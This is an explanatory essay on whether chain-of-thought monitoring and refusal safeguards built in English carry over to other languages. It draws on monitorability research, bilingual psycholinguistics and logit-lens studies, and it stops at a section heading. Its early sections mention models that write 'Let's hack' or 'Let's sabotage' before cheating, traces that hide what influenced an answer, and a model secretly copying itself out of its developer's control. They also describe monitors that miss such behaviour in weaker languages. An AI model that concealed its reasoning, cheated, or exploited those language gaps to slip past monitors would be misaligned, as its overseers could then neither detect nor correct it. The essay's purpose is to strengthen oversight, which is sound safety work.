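# Does oversight of an AI model's reasoning carry over between languages?

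## Where language enters the oversight of a reasoning model

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers oversee them partly by reading that reasoning, or having another model read it, and partly by training them to refuse harmful requests. Developers build and test both safeguards mostly in English, but people use the models in dozens of other languages.

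Suppose a woman in Dhaka asks a model, in Bengali, whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and adds that her uncle, who is a doctor, thinks it is fine. The model reasons in English and replies in Bengali that she can. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning for signs that the first is flattering the user instead of advising her. The monitor's builders validated it only on exchanges where the question, reasoning and reply were all in English. Here the prompt language and answer language are Bengali and the trace language is English; in other exchanges all three may differ. Although the monitor was validated on English reasoning, to judge the reasoning here it must also understand a Bengali question and a Bengali reply. If the model had reasoned in Bengali, the builders' results would be a poor guide to what the monitor would catch.

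### How a model comes to reason and to refuse

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives a fairly full account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek made such a model. The company started with a model that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly Chinese and English. For each training question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning between a pair of markers and its answer after them. The text between the markers is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Fixed rules scored each attempt on whether the answer was right and the markers were in place, but not on the reasoning itself. Training then made attempts that scored above the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and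 the reasoning grew longer.

The traces of this first version mixed English and Chinese. To reduce this mixing in the released model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. Developers can therefore partly choose the language of a trace, but DeepSeek warned that the model might still reason in English about questions in other languages.

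Models learn to refuse requests through further training, in which developers give them examples of good replies to imitate and then reward or penalise their own replies. DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, labelled each response safe or unsafe under set guidelines, trained a separate model to score responses using those labels, and used the scores as a reward. This teaches a model to decline requests like those in the labelled set, but the training is not guaranteed to carry over to languages the set barely covers. Models refuse fewer harmful requests in some languages than in English, a shortfall called the refusal gap.

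Several later experiments examine a model's internal state. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at a given layer is the model's internal state at that point. After the last layer, the model converts the state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

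A direction is a difference between two averages of such states. To find the harmfulness direction, researchers average the states for many harmful requests and subtract the average for many harmless ones:

*d* = mean state (harmful) − mean state (harmless)

How far a new request's state lies along *d* measures how strongly the model registers harm, and adding or subtracting a multiple of *d* can change what the model does. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) point out in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that researchers almost always extract directions from English text and assume that they hold in other languages.

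### The case for reading the trace

The main argument for trace monitoring also depends on the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe that information in a standard model passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Their position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, is by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. For a late layer's result to reach an early layer, the model has to write it down as a token and read it back. Any sufficiently long chain of steps must therefore pass through the text, which is the model's working memory. The model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, but on easier ones it may do so only because it tends to, and that tendency can change.

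They define a trace monitor as an automated system that reads the trace with other relevant information and flags suspicious exchanges, which the developer can then block, replace with something safer or review. People can do the same job on a smaller scale. The authors cite experiments in which models about to cheat wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces. They think the gravest harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require planning that the model has to write out, but they leave the question open.

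Their case depends on how the model is trained. If training rewards only the final answer, the trace can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. If developers also grade the trace, the model may learn to write one that looks acceptable. DeepSeek's safety reward covered both the trace and the answer, and its language reward applied directly to the trace. Korbak and colleagues do not rule out such training, since it might also make a model's reasoning safer, but they want developers to measure its downsides.

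The working-memory argument shows that intermediate results must appear in the text, but they could be written in any symbols the model can read back. The paper's case for legibility is that models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do, so "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought". Which humans can understand it depends on the language of the trace.

The best evidence that monitoring works in practice comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated or leaned on a hint. The company built 13 evaluations across 24 environments, of three types:

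- Some change the model's situation, for instance by slipping in a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the trace why the behaviour changed.
- Others use problems with only a few possible solution paths, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model took.
- The remainder test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as an exploited flaw in a coding task's scoring.

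In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer traces were easier to monitor. The models included OpenAI's own, up to GPT-5 Thinking, and three from other developers. Results were uneven, with very low scores on one test of reasoning about sycophancy. OpenAI cautions that artificial tests may not predict performance in real use, and its announcement does not break down the results by language. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found an advantage of traces over actions in two small open models, of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters.

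Newer systems have somewhat weakened the case for monitoring reasoning traces. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI already used trace monitoring on its internal agents, and promised to report monitorability for future frontier models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Models are also getting better at solving problems with no reasoning trace, which threatens the method because fewer tasks then require written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) acknowledges this concern, but reports that training aimed at monitorability can raise it, even in models where it had declined.

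### Reliance and disclosure

Monitoring a trace can fail because of low reliance or missing disclosure, which are easy to confuse. Reliance is how much the answer changes when someone alters or removes the trace. Disclosure is whether the trace states what influenced the answer.

In the ibuprofen question, the model could write a single line, that the uncle is a doctor and has already approved, and answer yes. This trace discloses the uncle's influence, but the answer doesn't rely on it. If the line is deleted, the model still answers yes, because the uncle's opinion in the prompt already determined the answer. In another possible trace, the model reasons about what ibuprofen does to the kidneys, concludes that a short course is harmless, and answers yes. This answer does rely on the trace, since changing a step of the argument changes the answer to no. But if the uncle is removed from the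 prompt, the model writes a different argument, which ends in no. His opinion influenced the reasoning even though the trace never mentions him. A monitor that checks traces for flattery would catch the first trace but miss the second.

Researchers test disclosure with a similar method. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the question again with an added hint that a Stanford professor favours a different option, and a second model judges whether the new trace mentions the professor. The test is meaningful only if the hint had an effect. Guan and colleagues estimate this effect by sampling the model 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, then taking the difference between the two rates of the hinted behaviour.

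A model can disclose far more in its reasoning trace than in its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale each did so in 97.8% of traces, but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of answers, respectively. These are the study's extreme cases, but a monitor that read only the answers of such models would miss nearly all of these acknowledgments.

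A trace can leave something out without being misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful to the model's computation without mentioning a hint. Guan and colleagues make a similar point about long multiplication. A model may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can do the arithmetic loses no information. How much a monitor can fill in depends on the knowledge it shares with the model, so a monitor that handles medicine in English well but Bengali kinship terms badly can fill in less when the reasoning involves those terms.

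Researchers test whether a model relies on its reasoning trace by altering the trace. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut traces short and inserted errors in them across several languages. They found that models rely on their traces to varying degrees.

### Why the tests are in English

A language's resource level is the amount of text available in it for training. Developers rarely publish the mix of languages they train on, so researchers estimate it from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, uses a detector that recognises 160 languages and publishes each language's share of its pages. Yoo and colleagues call a language high-resource if it accounts for more than 1% of pages, medium-resource if it accounts for between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it accounts for less than 0.1%.

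These labels are used inconsistently. Bengali is medium-resource on that list but low-resource in the older grouping used by MultiJail, a widely used set of unsafe prompts in several languages. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) found in *ABAQUS* that papers in the field had applied "low-resource" or a similar term to 1,073 languages, with from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. They propose a score from 0 to 100 based on six kinds of resource, including text collections, models, benchmarks and dictionaries. Nearly three-quarters of the 8,168 languages they cover score below 10. A language's share of web text can also differ from its share of a particular model's training data. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Qwen3, which comes from a Chinese developer, was trained on more Chinese than the web figures suggest.

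A language with many speakers can still have little test material. Bengali has about 260 million speakers, yet *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, classes it as low-resource for safety evaluation. By contrast, English is the language of 49.5% of websites in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, with Spanish next at 6.0%. These figures count websites rather than training text, but the gap is large enough that English should lead in training text too.

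Safety research is skewed even more heavily toward English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), finds that English dominates benchmarks, alignment methods and studies of attacks. A survey of nearly 300 publications, summarised in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), found that even well-resourced languages other than English get little attention, so scarcity of text cannot be the whole explanation.

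Part of the reason is probably the work involved. To validate a safeguard, a developer needs harmful prompts, labelled responses and a judge whose verdicts people have checked. These already exist in English, but for another language, someone who knows it has to make them. Researchers also developed measures of reasoning quality on English traces, so *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) has to test whether those measures work in other languages.

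### Four conditions for transfer

A developer who validates in English and deploys in Bengali is betting that four things are true:

1. The model represents the relevant concept in every language.
2. The trace drives the answer.
3. The monitor can read the trace.
4. Harm that the model recognises leads it to refuse.

Both safeguards depend on the model representing harmfulness similarly across languages. If a Bengali request for a poison produces internal states unlike those of its English translation, a harmfulness direction computed from English prompts may miss it. The model may also fail to refuse, because training tied refusal to the states that English prompts produce.

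It is less obvious whether the trace must drive the answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses the requirement as *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*), which is how much the trace *Z* reveals about the output *O* to someone who already knows the prompt *X*. If it is zero, reading the trace is no better than reading the prompt. A trace can be informative about an answer it did not produce, as the one-line trace about the uncle was. But a model that does not need its trace can stop writing an informative one without performing worse, so monitoring then depends only on the model's habit of writing informative traces. If a model relies on its trace less in Bengali than in English, there is less assurance that its Bengali traces will stay informative.

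The same analysis separates an ideal monitor, which extracts all the information in the trace, from a real one of limited ability. A change of language can widen the gap between them even when the trace contains the same information. *Monitorability Is Trainable* further distinguishes traces that are hard to understand from monitors that misjudge clear traces. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score traces for legibility and for coverage, which is how much of the reasoning behind the answer the trace contains. If a trace is in Bengali, for example, a low legibility score could mean that the trace is unclear or that the scoring model reads Bengali badly.

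A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. For example, its internal states may mark a Bengali request as harmful, just as they mark the English one, yet the model may comply. From the outside, this looks the same as a failure to recognise the harm, but the fix is different. A model that does not recognise the harm has to learn more about the language, while a model that recognises it and complies needs its refusals linked to what it already represents.

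## How bilingual people connect words to concepts, and what that predicts for models

The same ambiguity arises with people. A bilingual person who responds wrongly to a word in their second language may not have understood it, or may have understood it but made a mistake in responding. Psycholinguists have studied since the 1950s how bilingual people get from a word to its meaning. Their models of this process make fairly definite predictions about what should carry over between languages.

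### One store of meanings or two

In 1953 the linguist Uriel Weinreich distinguished three kinds of bilingual. *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a speaker of English and French who thinks of a knife. A compound bilingual has one concept attached to both *knife* and *couteau*. This arrangement is most common in people who learned both languages from birth. A coordinate bilingual has a separate representation for each language, so the two words may bring somewhat different things to mind. A subordinate bilingual has only the dominant language's meanings and understands *couteau* by translating it into *knife*.

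Early researchers tried to find out whether bilingual people have one memory system or two, and never got a clear answer. Kroll and Tokowicz, in *Models of Bilingual Representation and Processing*, argue that this question combined several different ones. A person could store the spellings of two languages separately but share their meanings. Storage also doesn't determine access, since two languages could share one store with only one available at a time, or have separate stores that both respond to every word. The difference between storage and access matters for language models too, because a model that does badly in Bengali may lack a concept, or may have it but access it poorly.

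People might reach the meaning of a second-language word directly, or they might first have to think of the first-language word. The textbook chapter *Bilingual Language Processing* calls the direct route concept mediation and the indirect route word association. In 1984 Mary Potter and colleagues compared the two by timing people as they either translated a first-language word into their second language or named a picture in their second language. Naming a picture has to go through the concept, because a picture contains no word to translate. Translating straight from word to word should therefore have been clearly faster than naming pictures. The two tasks took about the same time, which suggests that translation also went through the concept. Later experiments with people at earlier stages of learning found that translation was faster than picture naming, so the route seems to change as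 a learner improves.

### The Revised Hierarchical Model

Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart combined both routes in 1994 in the Revised Hierarchical Model. It has a store of first-language words, a smaller store of second-language words, and a single store of concepts that both languages share. The links between the stores differ in strength. For a Dutch speaker who has learned English, they are:

- From *fiets* to the concept of a bicycle: strong, because the speaker learned the word along with the thing.
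- From *bicycle* to the concept: weak at first.
- From *bicycle* to *fiets*: strong, because the learner memorised the English word as a translation of the Dutch one.
- From *fiets* to *bicycle*: weak, because the learner never needed English to understand Dutch.

A beginner who reads *bicycle* therefore thinks of *fiets* and reaches the meaning through it. With practice, the direct link from *bicycle* to the concept grows stronger, and the learner relies less on translating. *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task*, a 2023 study of bilingual brain activity, describes this account of learning as one of the model's main attractions.

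Kroll and Stewart based the model on an experiment in which fluent Dutch-English bilinguals saw one word at a time and said its translation aloud, sometimes from Dutch into English and sometimes the reverse. Some lists grouped the words by category, such as fruits followed by vehicles, and others mixed the categories. People translated more slowly into their second language than into their first, and grouping the words slowed them further only when they translated into their second.

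In the model, both results come from the route people take between words. The direct link from *fiets* to *bicycle* is too weak to be much use, so the speaker goes through the concept and then picks an English word for it. When several vehicles come in a row, the concepts of cars, trains and trams are all active, and their names compete. In the other direction, the speaker can follow the strong link from *bicycle* to *fiets*, which is quicker and bypasses the concepts, so grouping makes no difference. In the same paper, grouping also slowed picture naming, which has to go through concepts.

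Other evidence on the asymmetry is mixed. In *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation*, English-Spanish bilinguals named pictures and then translated words, some of which referred to the pictured concepts. Naming a picture helped them translate the matching word into their second language but not into their first, as the model predicts. But *Forward and Backward Word Translation by Bilinguals* (1994) found that a word's meaning also affected translation into the first language, which should hardly happen if people skip the concept when translating in that direction. The differences between the two directions were generally small.

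### The dispute over the model

By 2010 two psychologists who had long worked with the model thought the field should drop it. Brysbaert and Duyck (2010), in *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, raised five objections:

1. There is little evidence that people keep the words of two languages in separate stores.
2. There is little evidence that people can open one language and leave the other closed.
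3. Links through which a word activates its own translation would probably get in the way of recognising it.
4. The links from second-language words to their meanings are stronger than the model holds.
5. Some features of meaning belong to one language and others are common to both.

The last two matter most for this question. If second-language words connect strongly to their meanings, a weaker language may lose less than the model suggests. And if part of a word's meaning is specific to its language, two languages can only partly share the concept. The meaning of *poison* is probably much the same in every language, but the force of an insult may differ.

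Kroll replied the same year with Janet van Hell, Natasha Tokowicz and David Green. They accepted that the model needed revising after fifteen years of new findings. But they argued that its purpose was to explain how learners attach new words to meanings and how a person's history with a language affects the way they process it. Models of word recognition alone, they said, could not do that. They also described it as "fundamentally a model of word production", so evidence from reading would count less against it.

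In their rejoinder, *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps*, Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck (2010) reviewed the papers that had cited the model. Excluding work by anyone in the debate, they found 166 empirical articles, divided almost evenly between perception and production. If the model covered only production, about half of these articles were based on a misunderstanding of it. On the asymmetry between the two languages, 29 articles supported the model and 25 contradicted it. The split was 19 to one in its favour on the change with proficiency, and eight to one on the shared conceptual system. The count gives weak and strong studies the same weight, and only 13 articles covered shared concepts, four of which just mentioned the idea. Still, the change with proficiency and the shared conceptual system, which are the parts that bear on language models, had the most support,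 and only the asymmetry that made the model famous is in real doubt.

The dispute remains unresolved. A February 2026 study of late learners, *The effect of representational preference on second language lexical access*, still takes the Revised Hierarchical Model as its reference point for speaking, but for reading it uses the model Brysbaert and Duyck preferred.

### Both languages at once

Ton Dijkstra and Walter van Heuven introduced that model, the Bilingual Interactive Activation Plus model (BIA+), in 2002. It is a computational model of how bilingual people recognise written words. Huynh and Rodrigues (2025), in *A multimodal multiplex of the mental lexicon for multilingual individuals*, explain how it works using the word *room*, which means cream in Dutch.

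In the BIA+ model of bilingual reading, words from both languages are in one store. When a Dutch-English bilingual reads *room*, the letters activate every word they resemble in either language. The English word and the Dutch word both become active, along with their meanings, and compete. Each word is also linked to a language node, which labels it as English or Dutch. In an earlier version of the model, these nodes suppressed words from the unwanted language. In BIA+ they only label words, and they do so too late to stop the other language's words from becoming active. A separate task/decision system then uses the word system's output to choose a response.

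Suppose the reader has to press a button whenever a word is English, and later whenever a word names something edible. The letters of *room* activate the same words and meanings in both tasks. Only the decision system treats them differently, so the same recognition process can lead to different behaviour.

Much of the evidence comes from cognates, which are words with a similar form and the same meaning in two languages. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) describes an experiment from 2000 in which Spanish-Catalan bilinguals named pictures faster when the Spanish and Catalan names were cognates. People who spoke only Spanish showed no such difference with the same pictures, so the advantage must have come from knowing Catalan. Kroll and Tokowicz report that the effect appears even when the whole task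 is in the speaker's native language.

False friends, words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, cause interference instead. In a 2005 experiment that Tanwar and colleagues also describe, German-English bilinguals read English sentences ending in a false friend, such as *gift*, which means poison in German. The German meaning affected how they responded to the next word, even though they were reading only English. Watching a German film beforehand strengthened the interference. Kroll and Tokowicz cite two studies in which sentences reduced the other language's influence when they strongly suggested the coming word, but not when they were merely in one language.

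Guillaume Thierry and Yan Jing Wu found in 2007 that reading in a second language can activate the first, even when the words in the two languages look nothing alike. Chinese speakers fluent in English judged whether pairs of English words were related in meaning. They were not told that the Chinese translations of some pairs shared a character, as with *train* and *ham*, which both begin with the character for fire. The repetition did not affect participants' answers or speed, but it changed a brain response that is sensitive to meaning and repetition. Native English speakers who knew no Chinese did not show this effect. The bilingual participants had apparently activated the Chinese words without noticing. The result doesn't distinguish between the two models, however. Since *train* does not look like its Chinese translation, the activation must have travelled through the concept or along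 a direct link between translations, and the Revised Hierarchical Model includes both routes.

### Four predictions for oversight

These architectures have different implications for a safeguard that a developer builds in English and relies on in Bengali. The developer could compute one harmfulness direction, *d*(en), from English prompts and another, *d*(bn), from the same prompts in Bengali.

If a model's two languages share one store of concepts, as in a compound bilingual, a safety signal should transfer between them. The model should recognize a request for a poison as harmful about equally well in both languages, and whatever training has tied to the concept of harm, including refusal, should apply in both.

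In the Revised Hierarchical Model, languages still share one store of concepts, but some of the links to it are weak. The signal should then point the same way in Bengali but be weaker, and weaker still in languages with less training text. A monitor might still catch clear cases but miss borderline ones because their signal is too weak to trigger an alarm. If the model also reached the meaning through English, it would lose whatever English has no word for.

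BIA+ adds a stage after recognition. If that stage depends on the language, a model might recognise a Bengali request as harmful and still comply with it. Experiments on refusal test this possibility directly.

If a model had a separate store of concepts for each language, as a coordinate bilingual does, safeguards would not transfer between languages. The model might distinguish harmful from harmless requests well in Bengali, but it would use different internal states than in English, so a safeguard fitted to the English states would miss the distinction.

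| Architecture | How the two directions compare | What the developer would see in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | *d*(bn) ≈ *d*(en) | English safeguards work about as well |
| Shared concepts, weak links | *d*(bn) ≈ *k* · *d*(en), with *k* between 0 and 1 | Safeguards miss more, especially borderline cases |
| Shared recognition, late language-specific stage | *d*(bn) ≈ *d*(en) | Harm registers, but refusals fall |
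| Separate stores | *d*(bn) roughly perpendicular to *d*(en) | English safeguards fail; Bengali ones could work |

Weak links and separate stores are easy to confuse because either would give a low reading when a developer measures Bengali requests along the English direction. To tell them apart, the developer has to compute the Bengali direction as well. If it is short but parallel to the English one, lowering the alarm threshold for Bengali may be enough. If it isn't parallel, the safeguard needs new training data.

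The predictions also apply to a model that monitors reasoning traces, since the traces may not be in its strongest language. A monitor whose concepts are shared across languages, but only weakly linked to Bengali words, should catch blatant flattery in a Bengali trace and miss subtle flattery. A monitor with a late language-specific stage might detect the flattery and still return the wrong verdict.

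On the human evidence, complete separation is the least likely of the four architectures. Kroll and Tokowicz recount that researchers in 1984 rejected a model with no links between languages because it would leave people unable to translate. Language models translate well, so the same argument applies to them, although it leaves room for partial separation. Shared concepts have good support, though Brysbaert and Duyck point out that some meaning is language-specific. Cognates and false friends are strong evidence for BIA+'s claim that both languages become active, but weaker evidence for its separate decision stage, which BIA+ needs to explain how people still answer in the right language.

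### Where the analogy breaks

These predictions rest on an analogy between bilingual people and language models. Even good evidence for an architecture in people doesn't justify assuming that a language model has it, though it is a reason to look for it.

The biggest difference between people and models is that a model has no first language in the human sense. A person's first language is the one they learned earliest, usually the one in which they first learned about the world, and often their strongest. A model has only a strongest language. English is usually the most common language in the training text, but DeepSeek trained its model mostly on Chinese and English, and it is hard to say which should count as first.

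A model also lacks the developmental history on which the Revised Hierarchical Model depends. The link from *bicycle* to *fiets* is strong because the learner already had the Dutch word and the concept when they learned the English word. Language models usually train on all their languages mixed together and form their concepts from that mixture. A low-resource language is rare in the mixture, but it isn't introduced later than the others. The closest equivalent to a second-language learner is a model trained first in one language and then further in another.

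Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Naming Performance Through Laterally-Connected SOMs*, simulate human bilinguals with a program called BiLex, which has one map of meanings and separate maps of Spanish and English words. To imitate early or late learning, they start training the second language's map at round 50 or round 250 of 500. The version for Spanish speakers who learned English early correctly named 68.3% of the items in a standard picture-naming test in Spanish and 55.0% in English. Twelve real bilinguals averaged 62.9% in Spanish and 74.7% in English. So even a simulation designed around this learning history, with a shared store of meanings, reproduces people's second-language performance only roughly.

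The measurements also differ, because much of the human evidence consists of response times, often differences of a fraction of a second. An ordinary language model puts every token through the same layers, so it takes no longer to process a hard word than an easy one, and researchers have to look at accuracy or internal states instead. Most of the human experiments also concern single words, while a harmful request may contain no harmful word. The decision system in BIA+ handles tasks such as saying whether a word is English and has no equivalent of a trained tendency to refuse, so the prediction about refusal is based only on the order of the stages.

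### Word tests on language models

Zhang and colleagues nonetheless tried to classify ChatGPT by the old types in 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. They expected a compound model to do equally well in every language on questions whose right answer does not depend on the language, such as arithmetic. If ChatGPT did not, they would use tasks where the language does matter, such as puns and letter writing, to distinguish between the other two types. On those tasks, a coordinate model should behave differently in each language, while a subordinate one should produce what looks like translated English.

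ChatGPT did best in English. On 50 common-sense questions, it scored 68% in English and between 48% and 58% in French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. On factual questions, it scored 96% in English, the same or nearly the same in the other European languages, 80% in Japanese and 68% in Chinese. When it wrote job application letters in Chinese, fewer than 1% ended with the proper formal closing, and more than half used a literal translation of "Sincerely". It also explained an English pun about a bicycle being "two-tired" when the researchers gave it translations in which the pun no longer existed.

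Their most telling example is the word *bat*, which can mean the animal or the club in English but not in Chinese, which has a separate word for each. The researchers asked ChatGPT in Chinese for a famous brand of baseball bat but used the word for the animal, and it answered as though nothing were wrong. When they used the word for *tiger* instead, it replied that the question made no sense.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was largely subordinate, with English as its "native language", but had some coordinate features. The letters and the bats suggest that English was involved, but they do not show that the model translated every question into English. A model with both languages active at once, as in BIA+, could make the same mistake about bats. The lower scores are even weaker evidence. The researchers took them to rule out shared concepts, but in the Revised Hierarchical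 Model people share concepts across languages and still do worse in the language whose words are more weakly linked to those concepts. Each set also had only 50 questions, so a gap of ten percentage points is a difference of five answers.

Tanwar and colleagues used cognates and false friends to test five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: BLOOMZ, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Linguists checked the word lists, which paired English with Spanish, French and German. In one test, the prompt gave the model eight labelled examples and a new pair of words to classify as having the same meaning or not.

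| Model | Cognates | Translations with different forms | False friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 99.4% | 65.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3 | 94.6% | 72.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 94.2% | 71.6% | 29.1% |
| BLOOMZ | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90% |

Mistral and the two newer Llamas mostly treated words that look alike as having the same meaning. BLOOMZ scored 90% on false friends, but only because it called most pairs different, including cognates. Llama 2 fell in between, with 83% on cognates and 55.1% on false friends. Llama 3 got none of the identically spelled English-French or English-Spanish false friends right. The question was an odd one, though, because the model had to compare two identical words, and only the instruction indicated that they came from different languages.

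A fairer test gave the model a word, the name of its language and two possible meanings. For a false friend, the wrong option was the meaning of its lookalike, so the options for the Spanish *embarazada* were "pregnant" and "embarrassed". Average accuracy was almost the same for all three kinds of word: 69.7% for cognates, 72.8% for translations with different forms and 69.6% for false friends. The averages for individual models are lower, from 48.4% to 65.3%, so the similarity between word types is a more reliable finding than the accuracy figures themselves. This similarity suggests that the cognate advantage in the earlier test came from matching spellings and had little to do with easier access to meaning, which is the advantage people get from cognates.

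A monitor that made this kind of error might take the German *Gift* for a present and overlook a plan to poison someone. But both tests present words alone, and in a real trace the surrounding sentences would usually make the meaning clear. Context also helps human readers in this way.

Larger models also respond to the language of their instructions. In *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to act as native speakers of Dutch or Chinese, or as bilinguals who also spoke English, and asked whether words were positive or negative. Qwen agreed with English speakers' ratings on 21.0% of words when it played a Dutch speaker under Dutch instructions, and on 67.5% when it played a Dutch-English bilingual under English instructions. This looks like BIA+'s decision system, with a change of task producing a different response to the same word.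 But 21% is well below chance for a choice between two options, so part of the change probably comes from how Qwen worded its answers, since the scoring counted "joyful" as wrong where it expected "positive".

Yuan and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from Llama's internal states whether a word was positive or negative. It did better in deeper layers, and better under Chinese instructions than under Dutch ones. The difference between languages could mean that the model's links to meaning are stronger in Chinese, but it may also come from the words themselves. The test imitated people judging words from a language they do not know, so the Chinese instructions came with Dutch words and the Dutch instructions with romanised Chinese. A classifier can also pick up information that the model never uses in its answer.

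## Which language a model's inner layers use

Yuan and colleagues' classifier could not show whether Llama's internal states were closer to Dutch, to English or to no particular language. A common assumption is that language models translate their input into English, process it in English and translate the result back. If so, safeguards built in English would fit the model's internal processing whatever the input language. Researchers test this assumption by finding which words a model's middle layers are closest to. The language of those words is called the model's latent language.

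### The logit lens

Researchers usually study which language a model's inner layers use with the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Every token in a model's vocabulary has its own direction in the space of internal states. After the last layer, the model scores each token by comparing its state with that token's direction, then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. States have the same size at every layer, so a researcher can apply this last step to a state from the middle of the model. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers changed nothing.

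Write *h*(*j*) for the state at layer *j* and *u*(*t*) for the direction of token *t*. The lens gives *t* this probability, where the sum runs over every token *s* in the vocabulary:

*P*(*t* at layer *j*) = exp(*u*(*t*) · *h*(*j*)) / Σ exp(*u*(*s*) · *h*(*j*))

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, designed prompts that make the result easy to interpret. One lists four French words, each followed by its Chinese translation, such as *neige* with 雪 (snow) and *montagne* with 山 (mountain). It ends with *fleur* and an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be 花, the Chinese for flower. The researchers took the state at that quotation mark and applied the lens at every layer. With a vocabulary of only three tokens and invented scores, the calculation might go like this:

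| | "flower" | 花 | "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in a middle layer | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities in that layer | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Scores in the last layer | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Probabilities in the last layer | 1.8% | 98.1% | 0.1% |

The real model, Llama-2-7B, showed the same pattern. Its middle layers ranked "flower" first, although the prompt contained no English. Its last layer ranked the translation, 花, first.

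### English in the middle of Llama-2

Meta's Llama-2 models suited the question because they work in many languages despite being trained mostly on English text. English made up 89.7% of their training data and Chinese only 0.13%, though that 0.13% was still 2.6 billion tokens. Wendler and colleagues tested all three sizes, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively.

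Many tokens belong to more than one language. The token "an", for instance, is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore chose 139 Chinese words that Llama-2 stores as single tokens and whose English translations are also single tokens. The model had to translate each word, repeat it, or supply it as the missing word in a sentence. The researchers ran the same tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that start with the same token as their English translation.

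In translation and gap-filling, all three models showed the same sequence. During the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability, and the lens spread its predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. It then declined while the Chinese word's probability slowly grew, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. A map of the paths the states took also suggested that the middle layers favoured English tokens in general, not just the English version of the right word.

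The English word also came first in the other languages, and in Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. Llama-2-7B went through English when it translated Estonian words, even though only one of the 99 words was a single token. The exception was the task of repeating Chinese words, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary is responsible, because the detour through English seemed smaller for words that had their own token. All the Chinese words they chose were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

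The lens measures only the part of a state that lines up with the directions for tokens. To find out how large that part is, the researchers calculated what they call token energy, *E*, for the 70-billion-parameter model as it translated into Chinese:

*E*² = mean of cos²(state, token) / mean of cos²(token, token)

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A state that lined up with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does would have an energy of 100%. The actual states had far less:

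| Layers | Lens predictions | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Spread over the whole vocabulary | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | Concentrated on a few tokens | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Concentrated on a few tokens | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

So even where English led, most of the state had little to do with any word the model might produce next.

### Translation or shared concepts

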